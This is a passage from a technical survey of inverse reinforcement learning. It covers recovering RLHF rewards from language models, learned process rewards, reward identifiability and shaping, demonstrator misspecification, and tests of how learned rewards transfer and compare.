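log(π_E/π_early) = log(π_E/π₀) + log(π₀/π_early)

The reconstruction includes the second term, which is unrelated to the RLHF reward, so a habit learned from the written examples could be mistaken for an effect of RLHF.

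The recovered reward also depends on the choice of prompts. If accurate answers were usually longer on the sampled prompts, a reward for length would fit almost as well as one for accuracy. Prompts where the more accurate answers are shorter would help distinguish the two rewards. The reconstruction has no data on responses that neither model produces, so its scores for them depend on how the reward network generalises.

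An auditor with both sets of weights can compute log(π_E/π₀) exactly, up to rounding. The contrastive loss estimates this same log-ratio, so comparing the estimate with the exact value separates the reward network's errors from the problems above. IR³ needs only samples, so it can be used when the weights are private.

Even though Beigi and colleagues knew the starting model and knew that training had used the penalised objective, the reconstructed reward ordered 12% to 16% of pairs differently from the true reward. An auditor who does not know a model's training history would do better to treat a reconstructed reward as a source of hypotheses to test on new prompts.

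### Step-level rewards for reasoning

Developers can also use demonstrations to learn a reward for training a new model. *rePIRL* learns a process reward model, which scores every token of a solution instead of only the final answer. It adapts guided cost learning to mathematics and programming, with solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet as demonstrations. The training data contains 7,000 problems from each field, with four demonstrations per problem. Each round works as follows:

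1. The current policy writes four solutions to each problem, and a checker marks them right or wrong.
2. The correct solutions join the demonstrations, and the wrong ones serve as policy samples.
3. Each wrong solution gets the weight exp(r)/π, where r is its total reward and π its probability under the policy. The weights are then scaled to add up to one across the batch.
4. The reward network updates its parameters with the self-normalised gradient, using the average reward per token to discourage reward hacking.
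5. The policy trains on the checker's result plus the process reward, with the process reward scaled down by a factor of 10 or 20.

These steps depart from the importance-sampling estimator in three ways. The policy samples contain only failures, so they no longer represent the policy's distribution. Because the checker sorts the solutions, the reward is learned partly from the checker as well as from the demonstrations. Scaling the weights across a batch mixes problems with different normalisers, so a problem with a large normaliser can dominate the update.

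Long solutions make the weights even more uneven. After training, one model's policy had an entropy of about 0.11 per token. At that level, an extra 100 tokens typically lower a solution's probability by a factor of about 60,000. Unless the learned reward offsets this, the longest wrong solution in a batch receives nearly all the weight.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics and two programming benchmarks when the model always chooses its most likely next token. RLOO, a reinforcement learning method, here uses only the checker's result. PRIME learns a process reward from the checker without demonstrations. The Monte Carlo method scores a step by how often solutions that continue from it succeed.

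| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, maths | Qwen2.5-3B, programming | Qwen3-4B, maths | Qwen3-4B, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrations | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| RLOO | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| PRIME | 29.9 | 25.2 | 39.3 | 31.1 |
| Monte Carlo | 30.7 | 25.7 | 36.1 | 36.4 |
| *rePIRL* | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

The new method had the highest average in every column, but its lead in mathematics is uncertain. With the smaller model, it beat RLOO by 1.8 points, and about three quarters of that gain came from AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems, where the new method solved three and RLOO solved one. With 16 randomly sampled answers per problem, the gain shrank to 0.7 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger one.

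Adding the policy's correct solutions to the demonstrations was also important. Without them, the smaller model's mathematics average fell to 31.7, the same as RLOO's. In a separate comparison, importance weights worked better than giving the policy more updates between changes to the reward.

The clearest evidence that the reward is useful comes from training without the checker. A new copy of Qwen3-4B, trained only on the frozen process reward and a penalty for badly formatted answers, performed about as well as a copy trained on the checker's results. The reward can therefore guide a new policy on similar problems, but this doesn't show that it matches Claude's objective, since there was no true reward to compare it with.

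### A reward from a few chosen features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) introduces PARED, a method that avoids computing Z(x) or the probabilities of long responses. PARED describes each response by eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, the shares of five topics, and length. A logistic classifier takes these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, and learns to tell demonstrations from the policy's responses. The reward is log D, where D is the classifier's probability that a response is a demonstration.

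As in generative adversarial imitation learning, the reward reflects a density ratio and weakens as the policy approaches the demonstrator. Here the classifier compares only the chosen features. Its best prediction is a probability of one half for every response if and only if the policy and the demonstrator have the same averages for the features, their squares and their products. The classifier can therefore fail to distinguish the two even when they differ in ways that the features don't capture.

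In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with a separate classifier for each audience. A Gemini model compared each trained policy with the original on 400 new prompts per audience. The table gives the win rates, excluding ties.

| Method | Training from the original model | Training after supervised fine-tuning |
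|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 79.0% | not applicable |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Mean of helpfulness and harmlessness scores as reward | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED improved on supervised fine-tuning only when it started from the fine-tuned model. Even then, its lead over DPO was small, and the 95% intervals overlap. With Gemma 3-4B as the policy, PARED reached 61.8% after fine-tuning, but using the two scores directly as the reward reached 75.9%. So learning how to combine the features helped one model but not the other. Wiliński and colleagues caution that they relied on a single judge and that their intervals don't include variation between training runs.

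The small set of features made one failure easy to diagnose. When the classifier stayed fixed during training, the fine-tuned policy's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. Its win rate against the original model was only 58.1%. The classifier had positive weights on length and squared length. For adults, increasing the length from 574 to 1,480 tokens multiplies the classifier's odds that a response is a demonstration by about 11 through these two terms alone.

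By the end of training, the classifier usually rated the policy's responses as more like demonstrations than the demonstrations themselves. Refitting it to recent responses during training kept the average length near 648 tokens and raised the win rate to 85.8%. Removing length from the classifier's features worked almost as well even without refitting, with a win rate of 83.7%.

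## What demonstrations can and cannot determine about a cost

Three problems can make a learned cost wrong. The estimator may miss the best fit, for instance because its samples left out part of Z. Several costs may fit the demonstrations equally well. Or the demonstrator may choose in a way the model doesn't allow for. More demonstrations and more proposal samples reduce only the estimator's error.

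Theory offers some reassurance about that error. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, study environments with finitely many states and actions. Their target is the whole set of rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal. The number of recorded episodes they need grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and with a measure of how poorly the recorded states cover the relevant ones. Written as costs, the members of the set have the form

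c(s, a) = E[V(s′)] − V(s) + A(s, a)

where V is any function of the state and time step. A(s, a) is zero for actions the expert takes and any non-negative number for the others.

Demonstrations from an optimal expert don't show how bad the other actions are. Those from a maximum-entropy demonstrator do, because it sometimes takes worse actions, and takes them less often the higher their cost. Its action probabilities determine A as −log π(a|s), but they don't determine V.

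### What perfect data leave open

Even with a correct model and unlimited demonstrations, we cannot detect a constant added to every trajectory's cost, because the normaliser Z absorbs it. Adding a constant to the cost of every step leaves the trajectory probabilities unchanged only if all trajectories have the same length. For example, an extra cost of 1 per step penalises a 12-step route by 2 more than a 10-step route.

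Episodes of variable length have misled researchers about what a method has learned. In the simulated hopper task, an episode ends when the robot falls over. Gleave and Toyer report that a fixed positive reward for every step before the fall is enough to produce seemingly competent behaviour. Some network designs force the learned reward to be positive everywhere, so the robot may hop well whatever the method has learned. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms on tasks of fixed length.

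Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, described a much larger family of harmless changes, known as potential-based shaping. Give each state s a number φ(s), its potential, and replace the cost with

c′(s, a, s′) = c(s, a, s′) + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Along a trajectory, each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the potentials of the two ends remain. Gleave and Toyer prove that shaping also leaves a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator's behaviour unchanged, because it shifts the soft value of every action in a state by the same amount.

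The two-choice version of the running example shows the effect, with a potential of −2 for the right-hand state, 0 for every other state, and no discounting.

| Step | True cost | Shaped cost |
|---|---|---|
| First left | 0 | 0 |
| First right | 2 | 0 |
| Left, then left | 0 | 0 |
| Left, then right | 1 | 1 |
| Right, then left | 0 | 2 |
| Right, then right | 3 | 5 |

Both columns give totals of 0, 1, 2 and 5, so demonstrations on this road network cannot distinguish the two costs, however many are collected. Suppose roadworks divert everyone who turns right at the first junction to the left-hand state. Turning right still costs 2 and turning left is free, so drivers turn left 88% of the time. Under the shaped cost, both turns are free, so the predicted share turning left is 50%.

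The shaped cost fails because the cost of turning right includes the potential of the old destination. A cost that also depends on the next state could use the potential of the new destination, and shaping would then be harmless under any dynamics. But the demonstrations never include the diverted transition, so the learner has no data on the cost of that transition.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review this problem and the economists' version. They point out that −log π(a|s) is always a valid cost for the observed behaviour. This cost fits perfectly but only restates what the demonstrator did, and it can predict the wrong behaviour when the dynamics change. For language models, the prompt is the starting state, so the unknown constant for each prompt is the potential of that state.

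As with language model rewards, the scale of the cost is also undetermined if the demonstrator's randomness is unknown. If trajectories have probabilities proportional to exp(−βc), where a higher β now means more consistent choices, the data determine only the product βc. The standard model sets β to 1.

The scale of the learned cost doesn't affect which route is lowest-cost, but it matters to someone who wants to add a new £3 toll to that cost. If the cost already includes tolls, the ratio of the weight on time to the weight on tolls gives the value of a minute in pounds, whatever β is.

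### Data and assumptions that narrow the set

The roadworks that exposed the shaped cost can also help to identify the true one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two sets of demonstrations with the same reward can determine it up to a constant. The sets must come from sufficiently different dynamics or from different discount factors. In the running example, the calculation goes as follows:

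1. On the original network, the log odds of turning left first are 2.265. This is the difference in immediate cost between the two turns plus the difference in soft value between the states they lead to.
2. After the diversion, both turns lead to the same state. The log odds are 2, which is the difference in immediate cost alone.
3. Subtracting gives 0.265 for the difference in soft value. This fixes the costs at the right-hand state relative to those at the left-hand state.

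Only one constant for each of the two time steps remains undetermined. A driver with a discount factor of zero, who ignores everything beyond the next junction, would also turn left with log odds of 2. A second discount factor can therefore replace a second road network. However, changing the network at an unrelated junction, for example through roadworks, would reveal nothing about this one.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Garg, Shiragur and Ermon, 2021) gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which maximum-entropy demonstrations in a single deterministic environment are enough to identify the reward. Regular alternation between states can prevent this. Suppose every move takes a delivery van from a depot to a customer or back. Every 20-step trip from a depot then includes ten customer visits, so adding 1 to the cost of each visit adds 10 to every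 trip's total and leaves the van's behaviour unchanged.

Other kinds of data leave different aspects of the cost undetermined. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) classified these ambiguities in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, assuming unlimited data and a correct model. The table restates four cases in terms of costs. The last three assume that the level of randomness is known.

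| Data | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Actions of a perfectly optimal demonstrator | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal, including a change of scale |
| Action probabilities of a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator | Shaping, and how a step's average cost divides among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy choices between whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and the costs of unreachable transitions |
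| Noisy choices between segments of any length | The costs of impossible transitions |

How a step's cost is divided among its possible outcomes matters when their probabilities change. If a step has two equally likely outcomes, costs of 1 and 1 lead to the same behaviour as costs of −99 and 101, because both pairs average 1. If the first outcome becomes 60% likely, the average stays at 1 for the first pair but falls to −19 for the second.

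Choices between trajectory segments leave the least ambiguity about the cost, but someone has to ask people to make them. Gleave and Toyer note that making these choices takes more mental effort than giving demonstrations.

Economists often have to work with a single environment and fill the gap with assumptions. On a grid of 100 squares with four moves, the action probabilities supply 300 independent numbers, but the cost has 400 entries. The missing 100 correspond to one potential per square. Rawat and Rust describe the usual assumptions:

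- People's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the true probabilities, an assumption known as rational expectations.
- The researcher knows the discount factor.
- Influences on choice that the researcher can't see follow a known distribution.
- The researcher knows the reward of one action in every state, called the anchor action, or can write the reward as a formula with few parameters.

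The anchor is a strong assumption. In the running example, turning left costs 0 everywhere, and if we assume this, the action probabilities give the true cost of every step. If we instead assume that turning right costs 0 everywhere, the model fits just as well, but turning right at the first junction appears to cost 4 more than turning left, when the true difference is 2. After the roadworks, this model predicts that 98% of drivers turn left, while the true figure is 88%.

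The assumption of rational expectations can fail in a similar way. If drivers avoid a bridge because they wrongly believe it is congested, the fitted model represents their mistake as a dislike of the bridge.

Some predictions don't depend on the anchor. For example, adding one cost unit to the first right turn changes the totals by a known amount without changing the dynamics, so every shaped version of the cost predicts the same response. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) on which predictions remain valid when the reward is only partly identified.

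### Random outcomes and causal entropy

So far the demonstrator has followed the assumed model. The original maximum-entropy model is wrong in random environments, because it lets demonstrators accept a penalty to make lucky outcomes more likely. Gleave and Toyer trace the fault to the model's use of the entropy of whole trajectories. This entropy is the sum of the causal entropy, which measures how random the agent's choices are given what it knows at the time, and a term that measures how random the environment's responses are. Maximising the sum therefore favours actions with uncertain outcomes.

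The difference also appears in the backward pass. The soft value of an action is

- −c(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)] in the whole-trajectory model
- −c(s, a) + E[V(s′)] in the causal model

where the average is over the possible next states. The logarithm of an average exponential gives most weight to good outcomes, whereas the plain average counts each outcome by its probability.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of a shortcut that succeeds half the time, an accident costs 9.2, while the safe route and a successful shortcut cost 0. The whole-trajectory model gives the shortcut a soft value of −0.69, so drivers in that model take it a third of the time. The causal model gives it a soft value of −4.6, so drivers take it 1% of the time.

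The error also affects learning. Suppose that out of 1,000 drivers, 990 take the safe route, five take the shortcut and arrive, and five take it and crash. Given that reaching the goal costs 0 by either route, the causal model recovers the accident's cost of 9.2. The whole-trajectory model estimates only 4.2, and even at its best fit it predicts that a third of drivers take the shortcut. A planner using this estimate would put the shortcut's average cost at 2.1 instead of 4.6, so it would choose the shortcut over a safe detour that costs 3.

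Causal entropy removes this error but makes the calculation harder. Averaging over next states requires known or estimated transition probabilities, so the weights exp(−c(τ))/π(τ) are no longer enough. Causal entropy is unnecessary for a language model that writes a single response, but it may matter for one that receives replies from users or outside tools as it works.

### Demonstrators who don't fit the model

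*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines how far a demonstrator can depart from a model before the inferred reward gives the wrong optimal policy. One common model, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its long-run value under optimal play. It tolerates any departure that keeps the best action the most frequent one in every state. Maximum causal entropy tolerates a wrong β but not all of these departures.

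For example, suppose a driver's best route starts with a left turn, which the driver takes 60% of the time. The left turn leads to four roads, and the driver then chooses the best with probability 40% and each of the others with probability 20%. The right turn leads to a single route. The driver favours the best option at both junctions, yet takes the best route on only 24% of trips and the right-hand route on 40%. The maximum-entropy model therefore gives the right-hand route a cost 0.51 lower than that of the best route. Normalising over whole trajectories corrected one distortion in the taxi model, but it causes another if drivers make separate errors at each junction.

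In general, none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Suppose a demonstrator who discounts by a factor of 0.9 per step can choose a reward of 10 now or 12 in three steps. The later reward is worth 12 × 0.9³ ≈ 8.75 at the time of choice, so the demonstrator usually takes the 10. An observer who assumes no discounting infers that the later reward is 8.75 and ranks it below the immediate one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that even mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

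Pooling demonstrators of unequal quality causes a different error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) analyses a maximum-entropy model in which all demonstrators share one reward but differ in β. Each β is set in advance from a declared upper bound on how far that demonstrator falls short of optimal.

Their counterexample has one state and two actions, with rewards between 0 and 1. The first action is better. One good demonstrator chooses it with probability 1 − δ, where δ is small, and m bad demonstrators always choose the second. If β is 10 for the good demonstrator and 1 for the bad ones, then by their formula 27 bad demonstrators are enough to make the second action's fitted reward at least 0.5 higher than the first's. For any fixed positive values of β, a large enough m reverses the ranking.

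A low β weakens the evidence from each bad choice, but that evidence still favours the wrong action. The model can represent a careless demonstrator but not one who is reliably wrong. Estimating β from the choices wouldn't help here, because the demonstrators who always choose the second action appear the most consistent.

Kim and colleagues replace the likelihood with constraints that keep only the rewards under which each demonstrator falls short of optimal by no more than its declared bound. From the rewards that satisfy every constraint, they choose the one that best separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy. In the counterexample with δ = 0.05, the good demonstrator's bound of 0.05 limits the second action's advantage to about 0.053, while the bad demonstrators' bound of 1 excludes no rewards.

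Both methods were tested on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that work as shortcuts. The table shows how far the truly optimal behaviour falls short of the best possible under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps; zero is ideal.

| Demonstrators | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each new one knows one more portal | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
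| Each new one knows one more portal | Constraints | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Each knows one different portal | Constraints | 0.389 | 0.043 |

In the last two rows, none of the demonstrators is close to optimal, but together they show how to use every portal. Maximum entropy hardly benefits, because 19 of the 20 demonstrators walk past any given portal.

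A test with the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B gave similar results. Each of up to five demonstrators could use one arithmetic tool correctly and made dummy calls to the others. The test measured how often the learned scores ranked a correct response above one with at most one error. The average was 70% for the constraint method and 32% for maximum entropy, which is worse than guessing.

The constraint method also used the information that the baseline policy was poor, which the maximum-entropy method lacked. The grid test gave every demonstrator the same β, so it doesn't show how much well-chosen values would help. The constraints also depend on the declared bounds, and a bound that is too tight can exclude the true reward. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown in practice and suggest tuning them.

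### Preferences and planning errors

Declared bounds say something about the demonstrators' competence that their behaviour doesn't show. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* that some such assumption is unavoidable. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, a rule that turns rewards into actions with whatever biases the person has. For any reward, some planner produces the observed behaviour. The extreme cases include:

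- a perfect planner with a reward for doing exactly what the person does
- a planner that always does the worst possible thing, with the opposite reward
- a planner that ignores the reward and follows a fixed habit, with a reward of zero

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out these pairs, because a program for any of them need be only slightly longer than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. A realistic account of someone's preferences and biases contains more information than the behaviour, so it probably needs a longer program.

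The same ambiguity affects models that researchers use every day. Kang proves that two explanations of random choice predict identical behaviour. In the economists' model, people always choose what is best for them, but what is best depends partly on passing influences that the researcher can't see. In the machine-learning model, people value randomness itself. The same probabilities could also mean that people make mistakes.

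These readings lead to different advice. In the running example, the drivers' average cost is 0.445, while route A costs 0. If the variation is due to mistakes, always sending drivers along A saves them an average of 0.445 per trip. If it reflects private reasons, such as an errand on the way, always sending them along A leaves them worse off by an average of log Z, or about 0.412. GPS traces from these trips can't show which reading is correct.

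One reply is to study the planner where the reward is known. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on professional tennis players, who we can reasonably assume want to win the game. If we fix the reward and place some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, we can infer what they believe about their chances of winning from the direction of their serves. To apply a planner learned this way to tasks with unknown rewards, we have to assume that people make the same kinds of errors in those tasks.

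Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to learn the planner with a neural network. Learning it could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but the network only approximated planning, and the loss from that approximation outweighed the gain.

Asking people directly can also help, since a driver can explain that a detour was a missed turning. But people can misremember or misjudge their own reasons, so their answers need an error model too.

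## Tests of learned costs away from the demonstrations

A policy that imitates the demonstrator well is only weak evidence that the learned cost is right. When a method trains the policy and the cost together, the final cost has to be accurate only near the trajectories that this policy produces. The search for a new policy also reaches states that neither the demonstrations nor the samples covered, where the cost may be inaccurate. In the pouring task, guided cost learning's score fell from 84.7% to 34% when a new policy was optimised using the finished cost.

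In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) measured this gap in a simulated maze where a point mass has to go round a wall to reach a goal. They learned one reward by regression on true reward labels, one from comparisons between trajectories, and two with AIRL. They then trained new policies on each learned reward, both in the original maze and with the wall moved. The table gives the average true return, where values closer to zero are better.

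| Reward | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, original maze | New policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | not applicable | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression on labels | not applicable | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Trajectory comparisons | not applicable | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

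Both AIRL policies did about as well as one trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the rewards AIRL had learned failed at the same task in the same maze. Training succeeded with the other rewards, so the problem is probably the AIRL rewards and not the policy training. Gleave and colleagues suggest that these rewards are reasonable only on the transitions that AIRL's own policy makes.

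Imitation scores also don't show whether a method has learned a cost. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared AIRL with GAIL on a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. The demonstrator scored 1,538. GAIL scored 1,359, higher than AIRL's 1,239, even though GAIL's discriminator contains no usable cost.

A learned cost can be wrong even when a new policy trained on it succeeds. Suppose the learned cost ranks routes B and C in the wrong order in the running example. A planner that takes the lowest-cost route still chooses A, so the error changes its choice only when A is closed. Gleave and Toyer note that rewards consistent with the demonstrations may imply different best actions only in states that the demonstrator never visited.

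### Changed mazes and disabled legs

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL by learning a reward, changing the environment, and then training a new policy on that reward. They began with random environments of 16 states, where the true reward depended only on the state. When the learned reward was also restricted to depend only on the state, it matched the true reward up to a constant, and the policy trained on it was optimal under new transition probabilities. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped reward, and the new policy did only slightly better than random.

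In the maze, the agent had to pass the wall on the left during learning and on the right during the test. Only new policies trained with the state-only AIRL reward consistently reached the goal. State-action rewards favoured the old path, which the wall now blocked.

For the ant, Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled two front legs, so the robot needed a new gait. A policy trained on the state-only reward learned to face forwards and crawl with its hind legs.

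| What the disabled ant used | Average score over five runs |
|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy trained on the state-only AIRL reward | 130.3 |
| New policies trained on rewards from a trajectory-level discriminator | −43.4 and −44.8 |
| GAIL policy from the intact ant | −58.8 |

A policy trained on the learned reward made the ant walk, but it scored only 41% as much as one trained on the true reward. The comparison with GAIL gives AIRL an advantage, because GAIL's policy was not retrained on the changed robot. The trajectory-level method did retrain its policy, but it had already failed to imitate the intact ant.

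Restricting the reward to states also prevents it from representing costs that depend on the action, such as a taxi driver's dislike of left turns. On the half-cheetah, the restriction reduced AIRL's imitation score from 1,840 to 892, while the demonstrator scored 1,811.

Gleave and colleagues got the opposite result on the same maze task, where their state-only reward failed even before the wall moved. They also found AIRL slower and less stable to train than regression or trajectory comparisons. Fu and colleagues' result therefore shows that transfer is possible, but not that AIRL achieves it reliably.

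### Conditions for transfer

Fu and colleagues prove that a state-only reward transfers if the true reward is state-only and the environment satisfies a decomposability condition. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, and the condition requires chains of links to connect all states. If actions from one state lead to different next states, a state-only reward can include shaping only if those next states have equal potentials. When chains connect all states, every potential is therefore equal and the shaping disappears.

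The delivery van example from the previous section violates this condition. Depots are linked to other depots and customers to other customers, but no depot is linked to a customer. An extra reward for every customer visit therefore cannot be detected.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that decomposability isn't enough. They instead require the rank of P − I to be one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the demonstrator's policy and I is the identity matrix. But the van example meets this condition whenever the van can eventually get from any location to any other, and its reward is still ambiguous. So the rank condition can't guarantee transfer either. The proof averages over the demonstrator's actions, which discards the comparison between actions needed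 to detect shaping.

In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) show that the rank condition holds with high probability in large random environments. They conclude that poor transfer comes from the variance of policy training, not from AIRL itself. The van example weakens this conclusion too. Their basic random model also differs from a road network because every state can lead directly to every other, while one step on a road network reaches only neighbouring roads.

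Both papers recommend learning the reward with proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and then training a new policy on it with soft actor-critic, which reuses data from earlier policies and adds an entropy bonus. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou argue that reusing old data makes training a new policy more efficient but can make reward learning less stable. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead attributes the problem to the entropy bonus, which distorts the learned reward. If the demonstrator maximised reward alone, the learned reward has to compensate for the bonus by an amount that depends on how the demonstrator behaved under the old dynamics. This distortion is a form of misspecification, because if the demonstrator followed the maximum-causal-entropy model, the same bonus would appear in both the demonstrator's and the learner's objectives and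 cancel.

### Learning from several environments

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) reported the most direct recent test of re-optimisation in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They generated random environments with 20 states and five actions, in sets of ten that shared a reward but had different dynamics. After 100 demonstrations, they re-optimised each learned reward under 1,000 unseen dynamics. The table gives the largest shortfall from the demonstrator's performance, multiplied by 100. In the middle column, every pair of training dynamics differs strongly, while in the last column some pairs are much more alike than others.

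| What the method learned from | Evenly diverse training set | Unevenly diverse training set |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied actions from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL's reward from one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Reward from all ten environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward from actively chosen environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |

A reward learned in one environment did worse than copying the demonstrator's actions, and more demonstrations from that environment wouldn't solve this. Only part of Villin and colleagues' bound on the error shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. The rest comes from features of the reward that affect behaviour in the new environment but in none of the training environments.

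The active method chooses the environment where another demonstration would add the most information about poorly known parts of the reward. On 100 small mazes, it needed 20 demonstrations to match rotation's performance with 100. It often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator with no reachable goal moves at random, which reveals that the remaining squares have equal rewards.

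These experiments isolate the effect of the environment because the demonstrators followed the assumed model exactly, the rewards were linear, and every problem was small enough to solve without approximation. So they don't show how a neural-network cost fitted to human demonstrations would transfer.

The designer often knows where the cost will be used. For example, drivers may give demonstrations on a closed test track for a car that will drive in a city. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for taking the target environment into account while learning from the source environment, instead of fitting the reward first and transferring it afterwards.

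### Distance from a known reward

Benchmarks usually supply the true reward, so researchers can compare it with a learned one without training a policy. The simplest comparison is the correlation between the two on demonstrated states, but this can be misleadingly high or low. For example, it may be almost perfect because the demonstrations never reached the states where the rewards differ.

The correlation between two costs can also be low when they are equivalent. Suppose a bridge joins two towns. One cost function charges £2 for crossing eastwards and another charges £2 for crossing westwards. Without discounting, the two differ only by shaping, so they lead to the same behaviour. But over the four possible moves, crossing in either direction or staying in either town, their correlation is −0.33.

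Comparing total returns instead of single steps removes the effect of shaping when every trajectory has the same start and end. If the starting states vary, two unrelated rewards shaped by the same large potential can look almost perfectly correlated, because differences in the potential between starting states dominate both totals.

Gleave and colleagues' EPIC distance (short for equivalent-policy invariant comparison) removes shaping and scale before comparing. Written for costs, it works as follows:

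1. Choose a distribution over states and another over actions. Draw states S and S′ and an action A independently from them.
2. Replace each cost with its canonical version, c(s, a, s′) + E[γc(s′, A, S′) − c(s, A, S′) − γc(S, A, S′)].
3. Choose a coverage distribution over transitions, and compute the correlation ρ between the two canonical costs on it.
4. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent costs and at most 1.

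The average in step 2 cancels any potential. In the bridge example, with uniform distributions, both costs have the same canonical version, 0.5 for crossing in either direction and −0.5 for staying, so the distance between them is zero. The correlation in step 3 ignores scale. *STARC* (2023) gives an equivalent procedure, which scales both canonical rewards to the same size and takes half the distance between them.

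EPIC can detect differences between rewards that re-optimising once would miss. Gleave and colleagues compare two grid rewards that share the same best route when every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, one of the rewards makes a detour around a cliff worthwhile. The EPIC distance between the two is 0.27.

A small distance also limits the return lost by optimising the wrong reward. The loss is at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the distance, ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K measures how well the coverage distribution includes the transitions of both optimal policies. The bound applies to new dynamics too, but it can be very loose. With uniform coverage on a grid of 100 squares and four moves, K can be 40,000. If the reward has a similar size everywhere, the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.000003.

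The distance depends on the coverage distribution. To show this, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. The table gives distances from the true reward in the maze, computed on transitions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two.

| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture |
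|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Trajectory comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 |

The ranking of the four learned rewards is the same under every coverage distribution. Mirage looks almost perfect on expert transitions, but a new policy trained on it scores −30.4 in the original maze. The mixture of expert and random policies exposes the error because the expert gets round the wall and the random policy tends to wander afterwards. Very broad coverage has a different drawback, since it includes impossible transitions, such as jumps across the maze, on which a learned reward may be arbitrary.

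### Inspecting learned rewards

Researchers can examine what a learned reward responds to even without a true reward to compare it with. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) computed how strongly each part of an image affected a reward network's output, then used handmade inputs to test their hypotheses about what the network responded to. They had trained the networks by regression on true reward labels, which is an easier task than inverse reinforcement learning.

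Michaud and colleagues tested a network that had learned the reward for a small grid, where the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block in one of two corners. The network's output depended almost entirely on the image after the move, although the true reward also depends on the image before it, which shows where the goal was. Because the agent covers the goal on reaching it, they suspected that the network gave a reward whenever no goal was visible. When they removed the goal from the image, the output was close to 1. When there were goals in both corners and the agent reached one, the other was still visible and the output was near 0.

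This wrong reward still trained a good policy in a grid with two goals. The reward was slightly higher with one goal visible than with two, and the agent could hide a goal by standing on it. Michaud and colleagues point out that the same reward would fail if the grid contained an object that removed the goals, because the agent would go straight to that object.

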